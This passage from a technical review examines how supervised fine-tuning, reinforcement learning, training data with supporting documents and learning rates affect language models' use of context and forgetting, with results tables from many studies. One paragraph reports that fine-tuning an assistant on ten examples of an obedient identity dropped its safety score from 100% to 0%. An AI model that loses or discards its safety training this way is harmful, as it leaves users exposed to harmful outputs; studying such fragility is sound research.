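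Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, did this with hybrid models, which use ordinary attention in a few layers and an approximation that needs less computation in the rest. SFT on long written solutions to mathematics problems had made the models worse at finding hidden sentences. They then restored the parent's query, key or value matrices in the ordinary attention layers. The table gives results for a two-billion-parameter model on a harder version of the hidden-sentence test, with 128,000 tokens of text.

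| Weights taken from the parent | Hidden sentence | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All (the parent itself) | 88.0% | 4.7% |
| None (the fine-tuned model) | 48.4% | 34.4% |
| Query and key | 83.2% | 33.7% |
| Query only | 79.0% | 34.2% |
| Key only | 71.6% | 34.2% |
| Value only | 36.6% | 32.1% |

Restoring the parent's query and key matrices, which direct attention, recovered 88% of the lost retrieval performance with little loss in mathematics performance. Restoring its value matrix made retrieval worse. Most of the damage in this model seems to be in where attention goes, but that does not hold for every model or length. In a nine-billion-parameter version with 256,000 tokens, retrieval fell from 67.2% to 9.4% after SFT, and restoring the query and key matrices raised it only to 19.6%.

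SFT on ordinary instruction data, the Tulu 3 collection, instead raised the nine-billion-parameter model's score on that test from 67.2% to 78.4%. But Wang and colleagues found that recall fell in most released assistants, so the effect of general instruction training on retrieval probably depends on the model, its other training and the prompt format.

Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about real products, and its recall of older facts fell and did not recover during training. For each weight matrix, they then removed the single direction in which fine-tuning had changed it most. This restored most of the old facts but reduced recall of the new ones. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size, which changed nothing. The experiment tested stored facts rather than use of context, but it shows that a loss can be largely suppression even when it lasts until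 the end of training.

### Brief retraining and its controls

Retraining is the most sensitive of the four changes, but it can also teach the model something new. Zheng and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in their experiment with invented biographies, because the answers to the test questions were not in the retraining data. In another experiment, they trained a Llama 2 assistant on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity, and its safety score on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Then training it on refusals of ten harmful requests raised the score to about 99%.

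They take this as evidence that the original safety training had survived. But a model can learn one habit of refusing and apply it to every harmful request, whereas it needs a separate fact for each biography. Ten examples might therefore be enough to teach refusal from scratch, and a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score 99%. To check for both possibilities, the developer should give the same ten examples to a model with no safety training, and test both models on harmless requests too.

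An ability's return is stronger evidence of suppression when the training that restored it didn't practise that ability. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that mathematical ability lost in a later stage of training returned after training on format alone. Format training doesn't teach mathematics, so the model must have kept the ability.

The speed of relearning also helps show whether an ability is erased or suppressed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small model learned English and French, then trained only on English. Long before step 100 of the English-only training, it had almost stopped writing French. For a while after that, it recovered French immediately when French text returned to the training data. Its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about 100 steps, and relearning then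 became much harder.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model could still read French after it stopped writing it. They gave it French context and measured how well it predicted an English continuation. This ability declined more slowly than the ability to predict French. By the later stage, informative French context was almost no better than uninformative context at helping the model predict French text, so the model had lost sensitivity to context as well as the habit of writing French. They found a similar pattern with English and Turkish, but only in limited cases when they fine-tuned larger code models on formatting. The 100-step threshold is specific to their set-up.

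A developer can measure how much training the old ability saves:

savings = 1 − (steps the fine-tuned model needs) / (steps a model without the ability needs)

If the fine-tuned model needs 40 steps to reach the target score and the control needs 400, the savings are 90%. Savings near zero suggest erasure. Finding a control is hard for common abilities, but a developer can teach an invented labelling rule to one of two copies of the parent model, give both the same SFT, and compare how quickly each learns the rule afterward.

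### Marking the prompts that need context

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to limit the loss of ability during SFT. In the final version of their paper, published at NeurIPS in 2025, they trace the bias to training examples whose responses barely rely on the user's instruction, whereas they had earlier emphasised the shift in attention. They mark the examples that do rely on the instruction so that the model can learn to treat them differently.

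For each response, they calculate a context-dependency score:

score = average over response tokens of [ the largest share of attention that any head gives to the user's text ]

The user's text includes all the user's turns so far, and the calculation uses one middle layer. Suppose a response has three tokens whose largest shares are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Its score is their average, 0.67, which is above the 0.6 threshold, so the researchers add a special indicator token to the end of the user's instruction. After training, a user can add the same token to a prompt that depends on supplied material.

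At this threshold, they marked 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM, three public collections of instruction data. The score has two weaknesses as a measure of need for context:

- It counts attention to the bare request as well as to supplied material, so an example can earn a mark without containing a document.
- A 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama, supplied the scores for every run. Larger models can answer more questions from memory, so some of the marked examples may not require them to read the context.

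The researchers fine-tuned three base models on each collection, with and without the indicator. The table shows recall of the hidden sentence without a supplied opening, and general quality on MT-Bench, scored out of 10. Each arrow points from the result for ordinary SFT to the result for SFT with the indicator.

| Training data | Base model | Hidden sentence | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | TinyLlama | 98.5% → 99.2% | 3.73 → 3.74 |
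| ShareGPT | Llama 2 7B | 33.8% → 70.1% | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| ShareGPT | Llama 3 8B | 89.6% → 94.0% | 7.44 → 7.16 |
| UltraChat | TinyLlama | 100% → 100% | 3.90 → 4.11 |
| UltraChat | Llama 2 7B | 98.5% → 97.3% | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| UltraChat | Llama 3 8B | 100% → 100% | 7.24 → 6.85 |
| WizardLM | TinyLlama | 92.5% → 99.3% | 4.28 → 4.30 |
| WizardLM | Llama 2 7B | 73.8% → 92.5% | 5.78 → 6.23 |
| WizardLM | Llama 3 8B | 98.5% → 98.7% | 7.11 → 7.53 |

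Retrieval improved in six runs, stayed at 100% in two and fell slightly in one. Accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine runs, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

Wang and colleagues say that the method does not compromise general instruction-following. This is true on average, since MT-Bench scores rose in six runs and fell in three, with a mean change close to zero. But the run with the largest retrieval gain, Llama 2 7B on ShareGPT, doubled its recall and had a large drop of 0.75 points on MT-Bench. Four other runs, including Llama 2 7B on WizardLM, improved on both measures, so retrieval can improve without lowering general quality.

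The share of marked examples may explain some of the difference. The researchers suggest that the indicator can also pick up the style of the marked examples, especially when they are few and differ from the rest. WizardLM had the largest marked share, and all three of its runs improved on MT-Bench. In a separate comparison on ShareGPT, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the marked share from 14% to 7% and TinyLlama's MT-Bench score from 4.08 to 3.68. But MT-Bench is small, so differences of this size could be partly noise.

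The researchers added the indicator to every test prompt, including MT-Bench questions with no supplied material. Repeating the tests without it would show whether the quality loss disappears. If retrieval then dropped back to the level of ordinary SFT, the indicator would be switching on a suppressed ability. If retrieval stayed high, the training would have improved the model's use of context more generally.

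## Choosing how much training data depends on context

Besides using an indicator token to mark the training examples that depend on the user's text, a developer can change how many of them there are. An example with a supporting document teaches the model to find answers in the prompt, while the same example without the document teaches it to answer from memory. Each kind of example seems to weaken the habit that the other builds, so the right proportion depends on how people will use the model.

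### The same responses with and without documents

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned two copies of each of three base models on the same 29,000 instructions and responses. For only one copy, they inserted supporting passages just before the sentences the passages supported, and left the passages out of the training loss. They then tested both copies on 11 sets of questions, with relevant documents in the prompt.

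| Base model | All 11 sets, trained without documents | All 11 sets, trained with documents | Conflicting questions, trained without documents | Conflicting questions, trained with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Training with documents gave a higher score than training without them in 28 of the 33 combinations of model and question set. The gains were largest on the conflicting questions, where the document supports a false answer that counts as correct. Larger models showed the same pattern. In LoRA runs on Qwen 2.5 32B, the score on conflicting questions was 83.1 with documents in training and 65.2 without.

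This did not seem to reduce Llama 3.1's general ability. Its reported average on standard benchmarks was 68.4 after training with documents and 68.2 without them. The seven scores in the published table average 71.6 and 71.2, but the lower figures match an earlier version of the study, which included an eighth benchmark. These benchmarks are multiple-choice questions and a test of predicting a passage's last word, so they are weak evidence of whether the model still follows instructions.

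Lee and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. For each token of a response, they recorded which part of the text received the most attention. The document received the most for 60.6% of tokens in the model trained with documents, but for only 23.6% in the model trained without them, which attended mostly to its own response so far. They also ran each model with and without the document and compared its internal activations. The average cosine similarity between the two runs was 0.55 for the model trained with documents and 0.83 for the model trained without them. Adding a document therefore changed activations much more in the model trained with documents, though this measure can't show whether the change was useful.

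When the test prompt contained no document, the model trained with documents did worse than the model trained without them. Part of this gap may come from facts that the second model learned during fine-tuning. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the true answers in the training data with false ones and used passages that supported the false answers. The model trained without the passages memorised more of the false answers and forgot more of the true ones. This suggests that a company that rewrites its handbook every year can keep the handbook in the training prompts, so that the model learns to read it and memorises less of this year's version.

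The loss must exclude the documents, however. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to predict the documents as well as the responses, its score on conflicting questions fell from 72.3 to 47.0, below the 60.7 of the model trained without documents. The placement of the documents mattered much less, with an average over all 11 sets of 61.2 when they were in the user's turn and 61.5 when they were in the assistant's.

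### One mixed model or two separate ones

Most products receive some prompts with documents and some without. Lee and colleagues varied the share of training examples with documents from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, keeping the total number of examples fixed. Raising the share generally improved accuracy when the test prompt had a document and slightly reduced it when there was none. An even mix gave the best balance in a single model.

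Using two models worked slightly better than using the mixed model. Prompts with a document went to the model trained with documents, and all other prompts went to the model trained without them. Over nine question sets, each tested with and without documents, this routing averaged 56.7, compared with 55.6 for the mixed model.

That advantage is small, and the comparison may favour routing. Because the total number of examples was fixed, an even mix contains half as many of each kind as the model specialised in that kind was trained on. In the earlier version of the study, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), accuracy with documents was still rising at 29,000 examples, so a mixed model with twice the data might close some of the gap.

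Routing takes less memory with LoRA, because the operator keeps one copy of the base model and switches only the added weights. The routed LoRA version averaged 54.5, against 53.0 for a model trained on mixed data, 52.9 for one trained only with documents and 50.2 for one trained only without them. Mixing the data was barely better here than always training with documents.

The rule checks only whether a document is present. If a search tool attaches an irrelevant page, the prompt still goes to the model that relies more on documents. Lee and colleagues assumed that documents were relevant and reliable, but when they increased the number of retrieved documents to 20, the advantage of training with documents narrowed. They suspect that the model paid attention to distracting documents.

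### When the documents are missing or wrong

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested these cases by fine-tuning Qwen3 models of five sizes on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology, with a separate run for each subject. Each training prompt contained eight one-sentence "documents" written by another language model. Zero, four or all eight supported the answer to the question, and the rest came from another subject. The amount of text therefore stayed about the same while the share that was useful varied.

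The table shows accuracy on new questions, averaged over the four subjects. Each cell gives the results after training with zero, four and eight relevant documents, in that order.

| Model size | No documents in the test | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 28.6 → 26.1 → 23.2 | 47.7 → 72.9 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 11.0 → 8.9 |
| 1.7B | 40.6 → 39.3 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 81.2 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 22.6 → 17.7 |
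| 4B | 54.4 → 51.4 → 49.1 | 81.2 → 87.6 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.2 → 22.3 |
| 8B | 57.6 → 56.4 → 55.9 | 84.1 → 88.7 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.6 → 23.5 |
| 14B | 64.7 → 62.3 → 58.4 | 86.3 → 89.8 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 30.2 → 28.5 |

Training with relevant documents helped when the test documents supported the right answer, and hurt when the test documents were missing or misleading. The benefit shrank as the models grew, from 26 points at 0.6B to 3.5 at 14B, because the larger models already used supporting documents well. The harm with misleading documents stayed between 14 and 18 points at every size.

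Averaged over the five sizes, training with four or eight relevant documents raised accuracy with supporting documents by about 10.5 points. But accuracy without documents fell by 2.1 points with four and 4.5 with eight. Mixing irrelevant material into the training prompts therefore preserved more of what the models could do from memory, with almost no loss in their ability to use good documents.

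The drop in accuracy without documents was statistically significant at every size except 8B. The models also did worse than before fine-tuning. Without documents, the 14B model scored 63.5 before training and 58.4 after training with eight relevant documents. An unfamiliar prompt format does not explain the drop, since accuracy did not recover when the researchers added eight irrelevant documents to the test prompt.

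Training without any documents had the opposite drawback. In four of the five sizes, it made the model worse than the untuned version at using supporting documents, by 11 points at 0.6B and by 1 to 6 points in the other three. In all but the largest models, resistance to misleading documents improved while use of accurate ones declined, so the gains in resistance alone overstate the benefit of this training.

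Following a document that contradicts the truth raises a model's score on Lee and colleagues' conflicting questions but lowers it on Uzunoglu and colleagues' test. Both groups found that training with relevant documents makes a model more likely to follow whatever the prompt supplies.

### A shift from feed-forward layers to attention

Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that useful documents in the prompt remove the pressure to store information in the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 without a document and 0.95 with one. The loss is about 1.2 without the document and 0.05 with it, so when the document is present, training has little error left to correct by storing the fact in the weights.

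They support this with a short proof. A model given a longer context can always ignore the extra text and behave like one given less. The minimum information its weights must hold to reach a given error therefore never rises as the context grows. This proves that a model can store less, but not that training makes it do so.

To see where training changes the model, the researchers compared attention with the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which earlier research links to stored facts. At each training step, they calculated

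ratio = average gradient size in feed-forward layers / average gradient size in attention

A lower ratio means that relatively more of the pressure to change falls on attention. The ratio was lower with eight relevant documents than with none in all 20 combinations of model size and subject, and the difference was clear in 19 of them.

A change in gradients could accompany the change in behaviour without causing it, so they also trained only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers in the three smallest models, again with eight relevant documents. Training only attention led to accuracy 2 to 9 points higher with supporting documents, and 6 to 12 points lower with misleading ones, than training only the feed-forward layers. This is good evidence that changes to attention increase reliance on documents. The evidence that changes to feed-forward layers protect memory is weaker. Training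 only those layers led to accuracy 2 to 3 points higher without documents, and the difference was statistically clear only at 4B.

The effect may also depend on the task. In tiny models trained from scratch, more worked examples in the prompt increased reliance on those examples for operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic on digits.

### An early warning about instruction-following

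Two years earlier, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had found a different drawback in *Dancing in Chains*. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on questions about retrieved passages and on news summaries. The average grade GPT-4 gave its responses to open-ended instructions fell by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49.

Short answers in the training data could have caused the drop in grades, since a judge may mark down a reply for being brief. Responses averaged 6 tokens in one question-answering set and 23 in another, compared with 305 in the instruction data. The researchers therefore looked separately at instructions where the response had grown by no more than 10 tokens after fine-tuning. The grade still fell by 22.0% on these, compared with 36.8% on an unfiltered sample, so length may explain a good part of the drop but apparently not all of it.

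The reverse order also caused damage. Training LLaMA-7B on the document tasks first and then on general instructions without documents lowered its faithfulness score for summaries and written answers from 0.82 to 0.55. This score measures whether the passage supports what the model wrote. It fell for both short and long responses, but more for long ones.

Their remedy, called RESET, starts with a model trained on a mix of both kinds of data:

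1. The model writes several responses to each of a sample of training prompts, using different sampling settings.
2. Automatic judges score each response for task performance and for either faithfulness or instruction-following, depending on the prompt.
3. The researchers keep the best response to each prompt and briefly train the model on these.

| Training | Faithfulness on summaries and written answers | Instruction-following |
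|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B before training | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Mixed data | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mixed data, then RESET with 2,000 selected responses | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Mixing the data alone repaired most of the damage to instruction-following. RESET mainly improved faithfulness. That gain may be partly an artefact, because the same faithfulness scorer helped choose the training responses and graded the final model.

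The original damage probably came from training on a few narrow tasks rather than from the documents. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 9,600 examples, all with documents and with questions that varied in their roles, tasks and formatting requirements. The model's score on CL-bench, a test of learning from long documents, rose from 13.7% to 22.8%. Its score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar instructions about form, rose from 57.7 to 71.7, and its IFEval score rose slightly. The only notable drop was on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 20.9 to 18.7.

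A much larger model wrote the training responses, including its reasoning, so some of these gains may come from imitating a stronger model. Scores on abstract visual puzzles also rose by 16 points, which practice with documents is unlikely to explain. Still, the run shows that training entirely on examples with documents doesn't necessarily harm instruction-following. Just the first 1,000 examples produced about 70% of the gain on CL-bench.

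### Choosing a mix for a particular use

The choice starts with two estimates: how often prompts will contain a document, and how often that document will be right.

1. Sort a few hundred real prompts by whether they contain no document, a supporting document, an irrelevant one or a misleading one. With 300 prompts, an estimated share of 10% is accurate to about 3 points either way.
2. Decide which kinds of document the model should follow when they contradict its memory.
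3. Fine-tune small trial versions with documents in none, half and all of the examples, and test each on every type of prompt.
4. Multiply each accuracy by the share of prompts of that type, and add up the results.

The next table shows this calculation for three invented patterns of use, based on the 14B model results from Uzunoglu and colleagues. They varied the documents within each prompt rather than the share of prompts with documents, but the calculation is the same.

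| Supporting / none / misleading | Trained with 0 relevant documents | Trained with 4 | Trained with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 79.8 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| 40% / 50% / 10% | 71.2 | 70.1 | 68.0 |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | 71.2 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

Relevant documents in training help this model only in the first pattern, and four work better than eight. For the 0.6B model, training with eight relevant documents scores 6 to 19 points higher than training with none in all three patterns, because that model gained much more from learning to use them. If one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, the developer should give the more harmful kind more weight in the total.

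The result points to one of the following choices:

- **Almost every prompt has a reliable document.** Use mostly examples with documents, vary the tasks and formats, and add some irrelevant documents. Malu and colleagues found something similar with worked examples: leaving moderately similar ones out of training reduced accuracy on test prompts that contained them.
- **Both kinds of prompt are common, and the software knows which is which.** Train two sets of LoRA weights and switch between them. Compare this with an even mix first, since the advantage may be only a point or so.
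- **One model has to handle everything.** Start with an even mix and adjust it using the trial runs. If the software can mark the prompts that depend on a document, an indicator token is another option.
- **The documents are often wrong.** Improve the search or filter its results before adding more examples with documents, which would make the model follow the errors more often. Training on misleading documents paired with true answers might help, but neither Lee's nor Uzunoglu's team tried it.

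Whatever the mix, some of the documents should contain information the model can't already recall. But making all of them unfamiliar can lower accuracy. In *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision*, average accuracy was 59.2 after training on ordinary documents, 53.6 after training on documents that contradicted the model's memory and 49.1 after training on documents about invented subjects. The AllSpark Team had more success by changing the names and numbers in real documents, which kept their structure and detail.

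## Choosing the training method, learning rate and weights to update

The same training data can do more or less damage depending on the training method. Two teams found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than SFT, and traced the difference to who writes the training responses. A more tightly controlled experiment from September 2026 found that the learning rate (the step size of each update) mattered far more. All three studies measured forgetting mainly with standard benchmarks, so they provide only indirect evidence about context sensitivity.

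### On-policy data and the two directions of KL divergence

Ordinary SFT uses off-policy data, a fixed set of responses that people or another model wrote in advance. On-policy data consists of responses that the model samples itself as it trains. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses on-policy data, because it rewards the model for its own high-scoring answers.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it depends on which comes first. If T is the target distribution and S the model's, then

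forward KL = Σ T(v) × log [ T(v) / S(v) ]

reverse KL = Σ S(v) × log [ S(v) / T(v) ]

where the sum covers every possible output v. Suppose a letter can open with "Hello" or "Dear":

| Target (Hello / Dear) | Model (Hello / Dear) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the first row, the model almost never writes an opening that the target uses half the time, and forward KL penalises this heavily. In the second row, the model often writes an opening that the target almost never uses, and reverse KL gives the larger penalty. Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely outputs.

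SFT minimises the forward KL from the training responses to the model. RL with a penalty for diverging from the parent minimises the reverse KL from the model to a version of the parent's distribution reweighted towards high-scoring answers. KL divergence can also measure how far the fine-tuned model has drifted from its parent.

### Drift from the parent as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, comparing SFT with RL on the same prompts. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and six older benchmarks. As the new task improved, the older scores stayed nearly flat with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics.

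The researchers found that the best predictor of forgetting across training methods was the KL divergence from the parent to the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. In the language models, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, with about 500 runs of each method, it explained 96%, while the size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%.

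The classifier had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so a picture of a 4 could correctly be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. SFT on arbitrary labels (0 for every even digit, 1 for every odd one) did more damage than RL to the network's existing ability to recognise clothes. SFT on the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted did less damage than RL, so the harm came from the choice of labels rather than from the SFT loss itself.

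The same thing can happen with text. Suppose the parent solves a problem correctly in its usual style 60% of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. If only its correct answers are kept, 86% of them are in the usual style and 14% in the unfamiliar one, and the KL divergence of this target from the parent is 0.36. A dataset that always uses the unfamiliar style is just as correct, but its KL divergence from the parent is 2.30.

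RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the gap: the model writes its own data, and it also learns from its wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated them on the chemistry questions with four training objectives:

| Data | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | SFT | SimPO |
| On-policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

The two on-policy methods kept more of the older skills and drifted less than the two off-policy methods, which resembled each other. Learning from mistakes therefore made little difference. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled at every step, which suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit without a full RL system.

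### Why mode-seeking training can forget less

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen assistants of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task and "drop" is the average decline on the other tasks, both in points. A negative drop is an improvement. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

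| Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They also compared the models' chat replies with GPT-4's. The original Llama model won 41.6% of the comparisons. After SFT on Countdown it won none, and after RL on Countdown it won 42.0%. Given the score of zero, it seems more likely that the SFT model was answering everything in the style of the puzzle than that it had lost the ability to converse, but the researchers did not test whether a different prompt would restore that ability.

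These results are puzzling at first, because mode-seeking training should replace old behaviour with new, while mode-covering training should keep both. Chen and colleagues explain them with a simulation in which one peak of a probability distribution represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. If the model has only one peak, the results match this expectation. By the time the model had learned 90% of the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL (mode-covering) and 0.70 under reverse KL (mode-seeking).

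A pretrained model already has many modes, so a repeat of the simulation used a model with two, one on the old knowledge and a smaller one some way from the new task. Reverse KL moved the smaller mode to the new task and left the other almost unchanged. Forward KL stretched the smaller mode and moved probability out of the old one to cover the new data, which reduced retention of the old knowledge by 0.12. When the new task was further away, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

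The comparison is not quite even, because the target contains both humps but the training samples for forward KL come only from the new one. Forward KL might have kept the old hump if the data had included samples from it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) raises the same objection to a similar comparison, arguing that the result depends on what each objective has to match as well as on the direction of the KL.

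Chen and colleagues also tried an approximation to on-policy training that takes less compute. At the start of each pass through the data, the model answers the training questions, a program keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on them with the standard SFT loss. For two Qwen models on two tasks, this matched or beat standard SFT's accuracy on the target task and caused at most slightly more forgetting than RL. Generating all the answers once, from the parent model, was not enough to get these results.

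That last result suggests that drift depends on more than the choice of answers, because the parent's own correct answers are the correct target closest to it. Training must have overshot that target, perhaps because the model memorised a fixed set of answers or because the steps were too large.

RL can also cause forgetting, even within the domain being trained. In one run in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on single attempts rose from 23.7% to 34.4%, because gains of 28.2 points on some questions outweighed losses of 17.5 points on others. The share of questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 77.3% to 68.8%. This suggests that its answers became less varied, which may make it harder to steer.

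### How far to trust the drift measure

Later tests of whether drift predicts forgetting gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. When they trained a small Llama model on MMLU, for instance, SFT on another model's answers caused more drift but less forgetting than SFT on its own answers. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on a set of biomedical questions, with six runs for each model and dataset. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that drift does not fully predict forgetting. It found that RL preserved more of the parent's internal circuits than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

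Drift may be more useful as a warning sign than as a predictor of how much a model will lose. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on school mathematics, with and without LoRA, at three learning rates. Safety and helpfulness both declined as drift grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model at a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token. Larger models lost less at the same drift.

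For context sensitivity, the more useful measurement is drift on the context tests themselves. *TMS* (2026) gives a bound for any score between 0 and 1:

change in average score ≤ average of √( 2 × KL from fine-tuned model to parent )

The KL here covers the whole response to each test prompt. If it is 0.005 on every prompt, the score has changed by at most 10 points. At 0.5 the bound allows any change, so it can rule out a large change only when drift is very small and answers are short. Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift on the training prompts, which does not limit how much the score can change on prompts with a contradictory document or a persona.

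### Separating the learning rate from the data source

Comparisons of SFT with RL change many things at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, used distillation to vary them separately. In distillation, a small student model learns to match a stronger teacher's probabilities for each next token. The researchers changed three things independently:

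- either the teacher or the student wrote the text on which they compared the two models;
- the loss was forward or reverse KL;
- the learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The students had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 150 steps on medical, scientific or arithmetic questions. The table shows the Llama student's main results as ranges over both data sources and both KL directions.

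| Measure | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average score on seven other benchmarks | at most 1.3 points | fall of 11.2 to 14.0 points |
| Share of weights that barely changed | 85.3% to 89.6% | 51.9% to 60.0% |

The data source had a modest effect by comparison. The students didn't have to forget in order to learn, since with forward KL their accuracy on the trained tasks was 71% to 73% at both learning rates and with both data sources. Reverse KL was much less reliable, with accuracies from 35% to 72%.

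The gradients help explain that difference. For each token, the forward-KL gradient with respect to the student's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the first row of the letter example, that is 0.01 − 0.50 = −0.49 for "Dear", a strong push to make the word more likely. The reverse-KL gradient is multiplied by the student's probability, which makes it about −0.05. With reverse KL, a student that rarely writes "Dear" therefore learns it slowly, and the choice of training text matters much more.

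On-policy text did help in some ways. Students trained on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher on a harder version of the arithmetic task. In another test, the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English, while students trained with the other combinations switched almost entirely to Spanish. A developer worried about unwanted habits, such as replying in the wrong language, might care more about that result than about the benchmark average.

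### Whether the results conflict

"On-policy" means different things in these experiments. In RL, the model writes an answer and learns from its own successes, so the training target stays close to what it already does. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, but the teacher supplies the target probabilities for every next token. Piskorz and colleagues varied only who wrote the training text, while the other two teams also changed where the targets came from. The source of the text may well matter little for forgetting, while the source of the targets matters a lot.

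Chen and colleagues trained their smallest models at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, twice the higher of the two rates in the distillation study, so some of the forgetting in those models was probably avoidable. When they lowered the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT on the parent's own answers, forgetting decreased, but the model no longer reached the same accuracy, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. Distillation may have worked better at low learning rates because a teacher's full set of probabilities contains more information than a single correct token.

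Models can also forget at a low learning rate. The 38.5-point drop in Llama 3.1 8B came at 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the lower rate in the distillation study. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT at rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, and even their best SFT models forgot more than the RL models. The learning rate looks like the main cause of forgetting when the target is fixed, and the distance to the target seems to matter when the target varies. Shenfeld and colleagues varied both the learning rate and the target in their image classifier, but none of the three teams varied both in ordinary SFT of a language model.

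Other work supports lowering the learning rate, but the benefit is limited. *Forgetting in Language Models* trained models of only 6 million parameters on English and then Spanish. Lower fine-tuning rates preserved more English, but each further reduction helped less and required more steps. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) included a baseline called Low-SFT, which, judging by its name, used a low rate. This baseline learned its mathematics task almost perfectly but still lost about 8 points of general performance at each of three model sizes. The paper's own method, which holds the model near a moving anchor, lost less.

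The learning rate can also vary during a run. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on the forgetting at each step that is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the training loss. Keeping that product constant requires a low rate while the loss is high and a higher rate as it falls. For example, the rate at a loss of 4 would be half the rate at a loss of 1.

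### What the forgetting benchmarks measured

| Study | Benchmarks for forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, Winogrande, HumanEval |
| Chen and colleagues | IFEval, MMLU, Countdown, MATH, two safety sets, AlpacaEval |
| Piskorz and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA, IFEval, HumanEval, EQ-Bench, BBQ, ToxiGen |

Most of these benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, programming or safety. IFEval covers one kind of context-sensitive behaviour, following explicit rules about form. BBQ comes closest to testing the use of supplied text. Its questions are about short passages, and when a passage leaves out the information needed, a model that falls back on a stereotype answers wrongly. None of the benchmarks contains a document that contradicts the model's memory, a new task to learn from examples, or a person to imitate.

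Piskorz and colleagues' figure of 1.3 points is also a mean over seven benchmarks, so it could hide a fall of nine points on BBQ alone. Their results are a good reason to try a lower learning rate, but they do not show that it preserves the use of context. Goyal and colleagues saw context reliance fall while the benchmark average was still rising, and a low rate could delay that fall rather than prevent it.

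### Adapters and the choice of weights

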